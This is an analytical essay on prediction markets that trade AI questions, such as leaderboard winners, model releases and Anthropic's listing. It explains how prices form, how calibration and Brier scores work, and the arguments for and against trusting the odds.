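# Prediction markets as forecasts of AI developments, and their effect on decisions

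## How betting markets produce odds, and which AI questions they trade

In a prediction market, traders buy contracts from one another. Each contract pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not, so observers commonly read its price as a probability. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) recounts how Google, Microsoft and the CIA have all tried small internal markets in the hope of pooling what their staff knew. Public markets are now far larger. The two most prominent, Kalshi and Polymarket, list contracts on elections, sport, the weather and artificial intelligence. The AI contracts cover questions such as which company's model will top a ranking, when a laboratory will release its next system, and whether OpenAI will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work). People disagree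 about how far to believe these prices and whether to act on them, and much of the disagreement stems from how the prices form.

### From a trade to a probability

An event contract is a bet that usually pays $1 if the event happens. Suppose a contract pays if a Google model tops a certain ranking on the last day of the month, and it trades at 40 cents. A buyer of 100 contracts pays $40 and gets back either $100 or nothing. If she thinks the chance is 55%, she values the contracts at $55 and expects to gain $15. A trader who thinks the chance is 25% has a reason to take the other side. He can buy 100 No contracts at 60 cents each, paying $60 for what he values at $75. The market odds are the price read as a percentage, here 40%.

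Demand sets that figure, according to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*, and nobody at the exchange chooses it. A sportsbook sets odds with its own models and bets against its customers, whereas prediction-market companies claim only to match customers who disagree, as Contrary Research's *Are prediction markets doomed to fail* (2026) explains. The usual mechanism is an order book, a running list of the prices at which people offer to buy and sell. The buyer in the example takes the cheapest offers first. Once those are gone, the next contract costs 41 cents, then 42, and she has no reason to keep buying when the price reaches 55 cents. Each trader moves the price towards their own belief until they run out of money or are unwilling to risk more.

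The price need not equal traders' average belief, because it also depends on how much money each trader bets. Suppose ten traders have $100 each and are willing to bet all of it. Four put the chance at 90% and six at 30%, for an average of 54%. The price settles at 40 cents, because at that price the optimists' $400 buys 1,000 Yes contracts and the pessimists' $600 buys the matching 1,000 No contracts. If each optimist had $300 instead, the price would be about 67 cents, even though nobody's beliefs had changed. Real traders also differ in how much risk they will bear, which has a similar effect.

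The displayed odds are also imprecise. On 13 May 2026, a buyer of the Claude contract in Kalshi's market on the year's best AI had to pay 59 cents, while a seller would have received 57, according to Prediction Hunt's *Best AI at the end of 2026?*. This gap is called the bid-ask spread. The asking prices for the five companies listed added up to $1.07, even though only one could win, so treating each price as a probability would give a total of 107%.

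Traders can also sell before the event. In August 2025 a day trader, Foster McCoy, decided that other bettors had misread a ranking site in favour of OpenAI's GPT-5, and he put $4,500 into contracts on Google's Gemini at around 40 cents. He sold within hours at 87 cents. *Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, says that he made $10,000, but at those prices that is about what the whole holding sold for, and the gain would be nearer $5,300. A trader like McCoy needs to predict how other people's opinions will shift, and can profit without any view on who finally wins.

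### Dollars, points and plain forecasts

Kalshi and Polymarket are real-money markets. Kalshi developed in the United States, while Polymarket developed offshore using cryptocurrency. At Kalshi, an employee judges whether an event meets the resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether a contract pays. At Polymarket, holders of the cryptocurrency UMA settle contested cases by staking their coins on a vote, and the losing side forfeits coins to the winning side. According to *Mantic Monday*, Astral Codex Ten's column on forecasting, Polymarket's system works most of the time, with occasional high drama.

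Manifold works like these exchanges, except that most of its trading is in points called mana. Its market *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?* had drawn about 22,000 mana by July 2025, with Google at 52%. The market's rules tied its result to that of Kalshi's equivalent contract, so people could trade the same question in dollars or points.

Metaculus is a forecasting platform without trading. Users state probabilities, which the site combines and later scores. Wealthier users therefore have no extra influence, but nobody earns a trading profit by correcting a wrong number. Metaculus may also hide the combined figure for a time. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, discussing a forecasting contest on Metaculus, complained of opening an interesting question only to be told to come back in three weeks. On all of these sites, people forecast whether a question's written criteria will be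 met, so the wording can change the estimate. Another reader looked at whether the United States would enact an AI safety statute or executive order in 2026, and reported estimates from 5% to 80% depending on the judging criteria.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Market odds are well calibrated when events happen about as often as the odds imply. If 100 contracts trade at 70 cents, about 70 of the events should happen, and if only 50 do, the odds were too high. A single result can't show whether odds are well calibrated. For example, Kalshi's traders gave Angie Nixon a 5% chance of winning Florida's Democratic Senate primary in August 2026, and she won. HR NEWS's *Betting on the Ballot* (2026) reports the upset and correctly notes that events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty.

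The Brier score gives each forecast a number, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. These numbers are averaged over all the forecasts, and lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. The 5% forecast on Nixon scores about 0.90. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25, which is a useful baseline. Perfectly calibrated forecasts of 70% average 0.21, only slightly better, while perfectly calibrated forecasts of 95% average under 0.05. The Brier score therefore helps distinguish calibrated odds that are informative from those that tell a reader little, which calibration alone does not do.

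### Kalshi's market on the best AI of 2026

Kalshi's market "Best AI at the end of 2026?" has a separate contract for each company. By 14 August 2026 its trading volume had passed $8.72 million. The odds were 66.2% for Anthropic's Claude, 14.5% for OpenAI's ChatGPT and 9.4% for Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, according to the Brazilian sports paper Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão já negocia US$8,7 milhões* (2026).

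"Best" here means ranked first on the Arena leaderboard (also known as LM Arena). Under the rules in Solflare's *Best AI at the end of 2026?*, the Anthropic contract pays if Anthropic has the top-ranked language model there on 31 December. Arena is a public site where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The names appear only after the vote, and Lance! notes that votes cast after that point do not count. The number of people who use a product does not affect its ranking. ChatGPT's app had a billion monthly users in May, but OpenAI's contract traded at under 15 cents in August.

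Arena turns the votes into scores with a Bradley-Terry model, a relative of the Elo system in chess. Each model receives a strength, and the gap between two strengths gives the chance that one model beats the other in a vote:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

A win over a strong opponent therefore raises a score more than a win over a weak one. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) reports that three Google models led the table on 24 November 2026: Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,539, Argon at 1,528 and Neon at 1,523. By the formula, Carbon should win about 51.6% of its decided votes against Argon. The contract depends entirely on first place, which a preference this slight can decide. Whether blind votes measure quality fairly is also disputed.

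To settle these contracts, Kalshi uses Arena's ranking without "style control", a statistical correction for the appeal of long or heavily formatted answers. Arena gives every score a margin of error, and the column Kalshi uses, "Rank (UB)", places a model below only those rivals that are clearly ahead after allowing for these margins. Several models can therefore share first place. Kalshi breaks ties by score, then by number of votes, then by earlier release date. Its rules bar Arena's employees and anyone with material non-public information from trading.

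The favourite has changed during the year. A list of contracts from Solflare shows Gemini leading at 51% in January 2026 and Grok second at 24%, with about $509,000 traded. By early April Claude had 51% and Gemini 26%. Claude rose from near 58% in mid-May to 66% in August, despite Anthropic withdrawing its newest model, Claude Fable 5, for more than two weeks in between, after a US government order restricting foreign access. The favourite also changed in the 2025 market. The Deep View's *Prediction markets* reports that it opened in November 2024 with ChatGPT as the clear favourite, and that Grok stood at 35% for two weeks the following March before traders switched to Gemini.

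Much of this movement comes from how far away the deadline is. PredictMarketCap's *AI race prediction markets* (2026) shows that in March 2026 traders gave Anthropic a 97% chance of having the best model at the end of that month, 57% at the end of June and 48% at the end of December. The ranking was the same in each case, but the later deadlines left more time for rivals to release models.

Such releases came in the autumn. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reports that Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October. By 24 November, Carbon was the favourite in a separate Kalshi market on which individual model would be top on 31 December. That market and the year-end contract settle on the same leaderboard on the same day. The 66% for Claude, a price from August, is therefore a poor guide to the position in late November.

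### The other AI contracts

The contracts with the longest run of results are on which AI model is best at the end of each month. Polymarket traders bet on a company, while each Kalshi contract names one model, so a Kalshi trader who bets on one Claude model loses if a different Claude model finishes first. DeFi Rate collected the results from both platforms' data feeds, and the table shows every second month.

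| Month | Kalshi: winning model | Kalshi volume | Polymarket: winning company | Polymarket volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | gemini-2.5-pro | $0.29M | Google | $7.5M |
| October 2025 | gemini-2.5-pro | $0.28M | Google | $4.7M |
| December 2025 | gemini-3-pro | $0.47M | Google | $36.3M |
| February 2026 | claude-opus-4-6 | $3.23M | Anthropic | $22.5M |
| April 2026 | claude-opus-4-6-thinking | $1.41M | Anthropic | $21.1M |
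| June 2026 | claude-opus-4-6-thinking | $0.06M | Anthropic | $22.3M |
| August 2026 | claude-opus-5-max | $0.16M | Anthropic | $3.3M |
| October 2026 | none of those listed | $0.10M | Google | $4.2M |

In July and September, as in October, the winning model was one for which Kalshi had listed no contract, so every Yes buyer there lost. The two platforms can also reach different results for smaller reasons. For December, Kalshi will check the leaderboard at 10 a.m. Eastern time and Polymarket at noon. If its other tiebreakers fail, Polymarket will settle a tie by alphabetical order.

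Release dates usually trade as a series of deadline contracts, each on whether the release will happen by a given date. On 14 August, Kalshi's traders gave Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro a 1% chance of release before 16 August, 6% before 21 August and 27% before the end of the month, on volume of almost $490,000. Subtraction gives a rough chance for each period, with 5% for 16 to 20 August, 21% for the rest of the month and 73% for later or never.

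In June, Polymarket traders put the chance of a Claude Mythos model being released by the end of the month at 71%, according to Struct's page *Will OpenAI have the best AI model at the end of December*. In August, Kalshi's contract on a public release of Mythos before 2027 stood near 17%, with about $1.9 million traded. Anthropic had launched Mythos 5 on 9 June, but only for a restricted group of organisations, so the two figures are odds on different kinds of release.

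Prediction markets also cover company events. In May, Kalshi traders gave OpenAI an 84% chance of listing on the stock market before Anthropic. By 14 August, after Anthropic had filed confidential papers, they gave Anthropic a 90% chance of listing first. Anthropic listed on 19 November, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his weekly newsletter, *AI #195*. Two weeks before the listing, traders in Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* thought a value between $1.50 and $1.75 trillion was most likely, at about 66%. That market had drawn only $319,365 across seven valuation bands, and it was costly to trade: buying both Yes and No on the favourite band cost $1.056 for a guaranteed payout of $1. Kalshi has also listed a contract on whether the New York Times will win its lawsuit against OpenAI. In January the odds of a win were 61%, and the contract had drawn about $40,000.

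Fewer contracts cover government action. In 2025, Kalshi offered one on whether AI regulation would become federal law that year. When Fable 5 went offline in June 2026, Polymarket opened a series on when US customers would get it back. At one point the odds were 23% for a return by 22 June, 58% by 26 June and 71% by 1 July, according to Struct's *Will Zai have the best AI model at the end of December*. Anthropic restored the model on 1 July.

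Some traders bet on benchmark scores. Kalshi has nine contracts on which company will lead the coding table of LiveBench, a test whose makers regularly rewrite the questions so that models cannot memorise the answers. In late August the Anthropic contract traded at close to 60 cents. A panel of eight experts gave Anthropic a median of 35.0%, with 36.7% for OpenAI and 9.5% for a company that Kalshi had not listed, as the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). If an unlisted company leads, all nine contracts pay nothing, so their fair prices should add up to less than a dollar.

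Other benchmark contracts trade so little that a price may be one person's opinion that nobody has traded against. One on whether any model would reach an Arena score of 1,700 by the end of 2026 had attracted 57 traders and $3,761, according to Struct's *Will any AI model reach a Chatbot Arena score*. Together, the contracts on such scores had a volume of $95,000, with $38 of it in the latest 24 hours recorded by Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?*.

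Prediction markets also trade the broadest questions about AI. In January, Kalshi's odds put the chance of OpenAI achieving AGI before 2030 at 40%, with about $507,000 bet. On 10 October, Polymarket advertised a 6% chance that the "AI bubble" would burst by the end of the year. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) restated this for investors as a 94% chance that the AI trade would hold. That restatement is safe only if the contract's definition of a burst covers every way the trade could fail.

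### Size and legal status

Trading in all AI markets totaled about $20 million in August 2025, according to Hindustan Times. Polymarket's monthly market on the best AI model alone exceeded that in December 2025, but its volume fell to about $4 million by October 2026. Volume figures can overstate what buyers paid, because DeFi Rate counts each Kalshi contract at its $1 face value. A purchase of 100 contracts at 5 cents each is recorded as $100, although the buyer paid $5.

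By any count, AI makes up a very small share of prediction-market trading. *Gambling on the Wild West vibes* (Carr, 2026) puts Kalshi's volume in April 2026 at an annual rate of $178 billion, or nearly $15 billion a month. The year-end AI contract had drawn $8.72 million by August, less than 0.1% of a month's volume at that rate. Sport makes up most of Kalshi's activity. Carr puts its share at over 70%, Astral Codex Ten put it at 81% in January (and at 37% for Polymarket), and the Congressional Research Service, as cited by HR NEWS, puts it at more than 85%.

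Sport's dominance is also why the law is unsettled, and most of the industry's court cases concern sport. According to Contrary Research, US law did not treat prediction markets as gambling as of July 2026. By the autumn, the federal regulators who once tried to stop election contracts had "changed sides", in the words of HR NEWS. Around ten states were in legal action against Kalshi in May, arguing that its markets are gambling and fall under state control.

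## The case for trusting the odds, and for using them to check the news

Supporters of prediction markets argue that bettors have a reason to find out what is true, because they lose money when they are wrong, and that their trades combine what many people separately know into one price. Since anyone can read that price without betting, supporters say, a reader who meets a frightening or inflated claim can compare it with the odds before believing it. AI contracts are a fairly hard test of this argument, because their traders depend so much on leaks, rankings and social media posts.

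### Why bettors look for information

In 2008, the journal *Science* published a two-page statement in favour of prediction markets by 22 economists, including the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Thomas Schelling, and Robin Hanson of George Mason University. Bloomberg Tax's *Prediction Markets Get a Lot Wrong, and One Thing Right* (2026) quotes their claim of "mounting evidence" that such markets could forecast better than conventional methods. Their examples were elections, a company's printer sales and the weather. According to an extract in *Lobbying for Prediction Markets*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, the economists wanted legal protection for certain "small stakes markets". They were therefore endorsing something more modest than today's exchanges, where one month's market on the best AI model has drawn $36 million.

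Hanson described the incentive to the Wall Street Journal for its August 2025 report on AI betting, carried by Hindustan Times: "If you know a little more, you make more money." One of the traders it describes, Harvard undergraduate Rishab Jain, collects source files from Google's apps and watches the company's public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Google has to connect a new model to many products before launching it, so changes in the code can reveal an unannounced release.

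Jain also reads the X accounts of lesser-known researchers. The day before OpenAI released GPT-5, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a picture of the Death Star from *Star Wars*. A Google DeepMind researcher replied with one of the Death Star under attack, and Jain took this as a sign of confidence at Google. The reply is much weaker evidence than a change in Google's code, since a researcher might make the same joke whatever the state of the next model. But few people outside the company would find either clue unless they had a reason to look.

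Earnings from this work vary widely. Jain had won $3,500 since starting in June. Foster McCoy, the day trader who bet against GPT-5, had made $170,000 that year on $3.2 million of trades, or about five cents per dollar traded. Another bettor, James Cole, who had recently closed a company he founded, told the Journal that he speculates "with mostly instinct and 10 minutes of research" and that he was ahead so far that year.

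Markets also need bettors like Cole, because an informed trader profits only if somebody takes the other side at a bad price. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, supports Polymarket and made $58,000 betting on the 2020 US election, acknowledges in *From prediction markets to info finance* (2024) that this is a problem for small markets. He accepts that a skilled trader will not do a detailed analysis to earn a few hundred dollars. He also reports the view that most questions attract too few naive bettors for anyone to profit from, so these markets need subsidies. It is therefore much safer to assume that the risk of losing money makes bettors investigate in a market with millions of dollars in it than in the Arena-score contract, which had drawn $3,761.

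Buterin expects AI to change this. If software can analyse a question for almost nothing, he argues, even a market with $10 of volume could produce reasonably good information. He may well be right about questions where the evidence is public and the work lies in reading it. His argument is less convincing for a release date, where the useful evidence may be one line in a code repository. Many AI traders who have all read the same posts would add little information to the price.

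### From scattered clues to one price

The argument that prices combine knowledge is older than prediction markets. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against central economic planning on the grounds that nobody holds all the relevant facts. A shipper knows which steamers have empty space, and an estate agent knows which opportunities are open this week. Such knowledge goes out of date quickly and does not fit into statistics, so no planning board can collect it.

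In Hayek's example, a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin. The few people who know buy differently, and the price rises. Thousands of manufacturers then use less tin or switch to substitutes, and most never learn why the price rose. Hayek compares them to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials.

A release contract can work in the same way. Suppose it trades at 40 cents, which means odds of 2 to 3 that the model comes out this month. One trader finds a change in the company's code that is three times as likely if a release is near as if it is not. This triples the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%, so the trader buys until the price is near 67 cents. A second trader notices that the company has booked no launch event, which is half as likely if a release is near as if it is not. She assumes the 67-cent price reflects good evidence, so she starts from those odds and halves them to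 1 to 1. She sells until the price falls to 50 cents. The price now reflects both clues, although neither trader has told anyone what they know.

The example assumes that both traders have enough money to move the price, that the second trader learns from the price instead of ignoring it, and that the two clues are separate. If the second trader had seen a repost of the same code change and mistaken it for new evidence, she would have tripled the odds again, to 6 to 1, and the contract would stand at 86 cents based on only one clue.

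Hayek's argument also proves less than supporters of prediction markets sometimes claim. He shows how a price can carry knowledge to people who lack it, but not that every price does so accurately. A manufacturer has to pay the market price for tin whatever the cause, so he is right to use less when it rises, even if a speculator has cornered the supply. A spectator looks at the price of an event contract only to judge whether the event will happen. If a speculator has pushed up that price, the spectator is misled about how likely the event is.

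### Reading the odds without betting

Buterin calls Polymarket "a betting site for the participants and a news site for everyone else", as quoted in *Info Finance has a Future!* (2024) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. In what he more broadly calls "info finance", the designer starts with a fact that people want to know and then builds a market to draw it out of traders, according to the extracts in Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024). The bettors bear the cost of producing the forecast, which is a public good because one person's reading it leaves no less for others.

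Buterin's essay gives two examples from 2024. In the early hours after the US presidential election, he writes, many commentators were still encouraging viewers to hope for a Harris win, while Trump's odds on Polymarket were above 95%. The second example is Venezuela's disputed election in July. Like many others, Buterin had assumed that the protests would fail, and he paid them little attention. Then he saw a market, with more than $100,000 in bets, that gave Nicolás Maduro a 23% chance of losing power. He started to read about the protests and found that the opposition had a strong strategy, though Maduro stayed in office.

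DL News' *Prediction markets no riskier than stock markets* reports posts from December 2025 in which Buterin described using the odds to calm himself. Several times a headline had scared him, and he had then looked at Polymarket and found that people who knew the subject gave anything unusual only a 4% chance. His favourite contrast is between Elon Musk's 2024 claim that civil war in the United Kingdom was inevitable and the 3% chance that Polymarket bettors gave it. Buterin thinks critics should compare prediction markets with social media, where people gain attention by spreading fear and lose nothing when they are wrong.

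This is a good reason to prefer the odds to a viral post, but the two examples need some care. Musk's claim that civil war was "inevitable" had no deadline, which a contract must have. If the 3% covered a single year, and the chance stayed the same every year, the chance of a civil war within 25 years would be 53%. The odds were therefore good evidence against an imminent war but weak evidence about Musk's claim. A 4% chance may also deserve a frightening headline if the event is grave enough, just as a 4% chance of a crash would stop most people from boarding an aeroplane.

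The Venezuelan case is hard to score for a different reason. Buterin counts it as a success because the odds made him pay attention, even though the event did not happen. But if readers take low odds as reassurance and middling odds as a reason to read the news, almost no outcome can show that they were wrong to do so. One would have to check how well calibrated the odds are over many events to find out whether such signals deserve attention.

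Buterin himself warns readers never to trust the betting charts completely. If everyone did, he argues, anybody with enough money could set the odds, because nobody would dare to bet against the price. He advises reading the odds and the news together. If an article is sensational but the odds have not moved, the reader has reason to doubt it. If the odds are surprising or have changed suddenly, the reader should look in the news for the reason.

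### The Pentagon and Anthropic's value

The best AI example of this advice comes from early 2026, when the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never given an American firm. Many people saw this as an attempt to punish the company or even destroy it. Anthropic had no public share price, so Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, looked at Ventuals, a site where traders could buy a contract that tracked what the company would be worth when it listed on the stock market. The implied value fell 14%, from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then recovered fully within a day or two.

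Alexander then looked for reasons why traders might be so calm. They gave the designation a 28% chance of surviving, so most of them expected Anthropic to get it overturned. Even if it survived, the harm might be small. Anthropic said the designation affected only work done under the military contracts themselves, and the lawyers who commented mostly agreed. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, had written that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Under that broader reading, Anthropic could not have remained a leading AI laboratory, because Amazon and Microsoft supply much of its computing power and also hold military contracts. The dispute was also good publicity. Claude had ranked 120th in the App Store in January, and now it was first.

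Alexander wrote that he would not have considered this view without the markets, and that they had made it clear "to the point where I basically believe it". The odds helped him put an alarming event into proportion within days, as supporters promise. But they came without reasons, so a reader who looked only at the odds would have had to take the conclusion on trust. Alexander saw from them that there was something to explain, and he found the explanation in a company blog post and the opinions of lawyers.

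The recovery was also less complete on Polymarket. The chance that Anthropic would reach a value of at least $500 billion in 2026 fell from 90% to 76%, then rose to 83%, regaining half of the loss. Alexander took the two markets to agree, but the seven-point drop that remained on Polymarket is not quite "no effect".

Later events support the traders' general judgement but not their figure. In early November, Polymarket traders gave only about a 2% chance that Anthropic would list at less than $1.25 trillion, and that threshold is more than twice the value the Ventuals price had implied. The designation clearly did not ruin the company, but it is harder to say whether it did any harm, because Anthropic might have grown even faster without it.

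### The "Claude 5" rumour

Odds are much less useful for checking a rumour when the traders have heard the same rumour. At the start of February 2026, developers found the name "claude-sonnet-5", followed by the digits 20260203, in a log from Vertex AI, Google's service for running AI models. Çıtak (2026), in the technology outlet Dataconomy, reported that Anthropic might therefore launch Claude Sonnet 5 on 3 February. The article is dated 4 February, the day after the supposed launch date. Anthropic had confirmed nothing, but that month the odds of a "Claude 5" by 31 March were 86%.

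Anthropic did release new models that month, under different names. Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6*, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 came out on 17 February, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Sonnet 4.6*. Neither could settle the contract as Yes, because the rules in Polymarket's *Claude 5 released by…?* require a model named Claude 5, or one that people recognise as the successor to Claude 4 in the way that Claude 3 succeeded Claude 2. The rules exclude "Products labeled as Claude 4.5 or similar". The model must also be open to the public, so a private trial would not count.

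The March contract must therefore have resolved No. In mid-May the market's page still described Claude 5 as unreleased, and Orrery's *Will Claude 5 be released by May 31, 2026?* shows the March contract at zero in late April. A companion contract had the same rules but a 15 March deadline. It had 747 traders, and Struct's records show that its last Yes contracts sold for a tenth of a cent.

A forecast of 86% for something that does not happen has a Brier score of 0.74, about three times as bad as a forecast of 50%, but one miss cannot show that the odds were badly calibrated. The more serious problem is that the odds could mislead someone who read about the leak and checked them for a second opinion. They would have seemed to confirm the leak, when the traders may have had little else to go on. Nobody can tell from the price whether 86% came from several separate clues or from one clue that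 traders had counted more than once.

A famous person can have the same effect as a leak. After GPT-5 appeared in August 2025, Musk posted repeatedly that his company's chatbot, Grok, was better. The price of the contract on Grok rose by more than 500% within hours, according to the Journal, but soon lost nearly all of the gain. Anyone who checked Musk's boast against the odds while the price was rising would have found them moving in his favour.

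Supporters can reply that both prices came down. A sceptic in February could buy No on Claude 5 for roughly 14 cents and collect a dollar, a sevenfold return, and such profits attract people who can tell a weak rumour from a strong one. Traders treated a later leak with more suspicion. According to a commentary on the market's page in mid-May, signs of a "Claude 5 Alpha" pointed to an imminent launch, but the odds at the time were 6% for a release by the end of May and 18% by the end of June. May passed without a release, so the 6% looks sensible. Anthropic then launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and if that model counts as Claude 5, the traders were too sceptical about June. Even when prices do correct, a later correction is of limited help to someone who needs to decide today what to believe.

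### When the contract and the claim differ

A reader can check a claim against the odds only if the contract covers that claim, and contracts with similar titles can have different terms. In March 2026, Polymarket opened a market on the release of Claude Mythos, after a leak suggested that Anthropic thought the model might be too powerful to release at once. The contract would pay out only for Mythos itself or a model with all the features described in the leak. On 9 June, shortly after Claude Fable 5 came out, Polymarket added that any model with "Mythos" in its official name, or that Anthropic officially described as "Mythos-class" or similar, would also count. Fanpage.it's *Polymarket ha fatto arrabbiare chi ha scommesso sull'arrivo di Claude Mythos* reports that this infuriated bettors, who objected that Fable was far more limited than the model in the leak. The odds from 8 June and 10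 June were therefore for different questions, even though the market's title was the same.

Kalshi's contract on Claude 5 was worded "A model called Claude 5 or greater". Solflare's *When will Anthropic release Claude 5?* shows odds of 99% for a release before 1 September, 88% before 1 October and 94% before 1 November. These can't all be right, since a model released before September has also been released before October, but a reader who saw only one of the figures would have no sign of the problem. One likely explanation is that some of them come from old trades that nobody had corrected. The rules on the same page also name OpenAI as the source that will verify Anthropic's release, which looks like a drafting mistake.

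Many claims about AI have no contract. No scheduled event will settle, for example, whether a company's safety report is misleading or whether a viral post exaggerates what a model did. Buterin's essay describes a solution, which he credits to Hanson. Suppose a trusted panel could judge such posts, but only slowly and at great expense. Traders bet on what the panel would decide about each of 10,000 posts. The panel then judges one post, chosen at random, and bets on that post pay out according to its ruling. Traders get back their bets on the other posts. Readers would have an estimate of the panel's verdict on all 10,000 posts, and the panel would have to judge only one.

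The reward is again a problem, because a trader who would expect to gain $15 from an ordinary bet can expect only 0.15 cents when one bet in 10,000 counts. Buterin proposes a small subsidy for each market and relies on AI traders to make the research cheap. The scheme will therefore work only if his forecast about AI traders is right, and today's exchanges offer nothing like it for news about AI.

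### Odds in the news and in chatbots

Many people now see odds without looking for them, on CNN and CNBC, in Dow Jones publications, and through Google and ChatGPT. In *The Media Needs to Dig Deeper Into the Value Claims* (2026), Subramaniam Vincent, who directs journalism and media ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, objects that while news organisations pay for the polls they commission, prediction-market platforms pay media companies to show their odds. He calls this "paid sourcing" and wants CNN to tell viewers that Kalshi pays it. More Perfect Union, a media outlet that covers working-class issues, rejected an approach from Polymarket and made a critical video about prediction markets.

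Vincent also objects to the word "chance". When CNN's chief data analyst, Harry Enten, cited Kalshi to give the Republicans a 14% chance of holding the House of Representatives, viewers would have taken this as a plain probability. Vincent argues that it is closer to an average of bettors' beliefs weighted by their wealth. He is right that a price can change without anyone changing their beliefs, if the money behind each belief changes. But a pollster's model or an expert's guess also depends on whose judgement goes into it, and people still call the result a probability. Viewers need to know how often such figures turn out right. The payments do not make the odds wrong either, but they give broadcasters a reason to show the odds more often, and with less criticism, than their accuracy justifies.

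Software can now turn odds into news without a journalist. In 2024 the writer Packy McCormick produced a video using odds from Polymarket and context from the AI systems Perplexity and Grok. ChatGPT wrote the script, and an AI copy of McCormick's voice read it. Marginal Revolution praised the result as informative. Such a system also repeats any errors in the odds. In February 2026 it could have reported an 86% chance of Claude 5 and cited as context the same leak that traders were already relying on.

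Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, a preprint from a researcher at a private firm in Dubai, argues that odds tend to gain authority before they earn it. A public price tells people what may happen and also what others with money appear to expect. Donors, journalists and executives can then act on the same number, and their actions may change the result. In the paper's notation, the outcome O depends on the underlying facts X, on chance ε and on the market price p:

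O = f(X, p, ε)

If a market's odds have no effect on an event, the market only forecasts it. If higher odds make the event more likely, the forecast is partly self-fulfilling. A forecast can also be self-defeating, for instance when a candidate's supporters see high odds and don't bother to vote.

The main example is Polymarket's market on the 2024 US presidential election. Nechepurenko finds that it had the most influence between June and August, when President Biden's candidacy was collapsing. The odds that Biden would withdraw rose from about 19% to roughly 50% in a day around his June debate, and became part of the news coverage. Yet in those months a fairly small order could still move prices a long way. The market became much harder to move only as the election approached. After the debate, the price of a Trump victory jumped by 11 cents, but only two cents of that remained four hours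 later.

Nechepurenko also proposes an index of how likely a price move is to influence people. It multiplies measures of whether the move lasts, whether traders mostly agree on its direction, and whether many people are trading. The debate scores about 0.15. After the attempt to assassinate Trump in July, the price rose by a similar amount and stayed there, and that event scores about 0.68. These scores are rough because the data did not include how concentrated the trading was, so Nechepurenko assumed a moderate level for every event. The index also rises when nearly all trades go in one direction. Nechepurenko takes this as agreement, but notes that manipulation of a thin market can look the same.

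The paper is more persuasive about the timing than about the effects. Nechepurenko acknowledges that donors and journalists were also reacting to polls, party gossip and the debate itself, and that no existing study isolates the influence of the odds. Earlier research cited in the paper found that the effects of public forecasts are mixed and often overstated. It is also unclear how far the argument extends to AI. A laboratory is unlikely to finish a model sooner because traders expect it to. The odds on Anthropic's survival could more plausibly have affected the outcome, since customers and investors who believed the company would fail could have helped cause its failure.

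Buterin's advice to read the odds together with the news partly answers these worries. It suits a reader like him, who opens the market's page and can see how much people have bet and what the rules require. A television viewer or chatbot user may get only the percentage, without the trading volume, wording or recent price history needed to judge whether to believe it.

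## The case that AI betting markets serve bettors, not decision makers

Dan Schwarz argues in a 2026 essay for Asterisk that a price can be accurate and still not help anyone make a decision, because exchanges list the questions that people like to bet on. Schwarz built Google's current internal prediction market in 2020 and later became chief technology officer of Metaculus. He counts himself among the optimists who expected larger markets to give everyone more foresight. He now runs FutureSearch, which provides AI forecasters, so he has a commercial interest in the alternative he prefers.

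### Five uses of a forecast

Schwarz judges a market by whether anyone besides its bettors wants the answer, and he lists five ways the odds could be useful to other people. They could alert people to a risk, as when Schwarz learned of COVID-19 from Metaculus in February 2020 and cancelled a trip. They could show how much a news event matters, as when the odds of a US recession rose from about 25% to 35% after the Strait of Hormuz closed. They could help businesses plan around a policy, or help the public judge a leader's claims. They could also provide new information, such as when AI will reach a milestone.

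He started with about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, mostly from January 2024 to early March 2026, and removed sport, cryptocurrency, entertainment and other categories that he considered useless. He then used FutureSearch's tools to sort the remaining 13,500, and 6,797 of them fitted one of the five uses.

| Use | Markets | Volume | Schwarz's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of risks | 2,821 | $3.8 billion | Useful, especially for wars |
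| Interpreting news | 1,647 | $1.25 billion | 85% of volume is on US interest rates, which others already forecast |
| Planning around policy | 1,710 | $1.42 billion | A few famous questions dominate; those on tariffs are the most valuable |
| Judging leaders' claims | 184 | $173 million | Two-thirds of volume is speculation about the Epstein files |
| New information: AI contracts | Some dozens | $25 million | People want the information, but the contracts are poor |

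Schwarz's figure of $25 million is hard to reconcile with DeFi Rate's figure of $36 million in volume for Polymarket's best-model market in December 2025 alone. He may have counted fewer contracts or measured volume differently. A larger total would not weaken his criticism, which is about the quality of the contracts. He cannot imagine that a person choosing a model provider, a firm choosing a supplier or a policymaker choosing a regulation would learn much from them. For example, he criticizes Kalshi's weekly series on the best AI for covering too short a period and relying on Arena's votes.

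This is one experienced person's judgement, and he reports no survey of firms or officials. Longer contracts also look more useful than his example. In March 2026, traders were almost sure that Anthropic would lead at the end of that month but gave it only about an even chance of leading at the end of December. A company about to sign a three-year deal with one AI supplier could sensibly treat that uncertainty as a reason to keep the right to switch.

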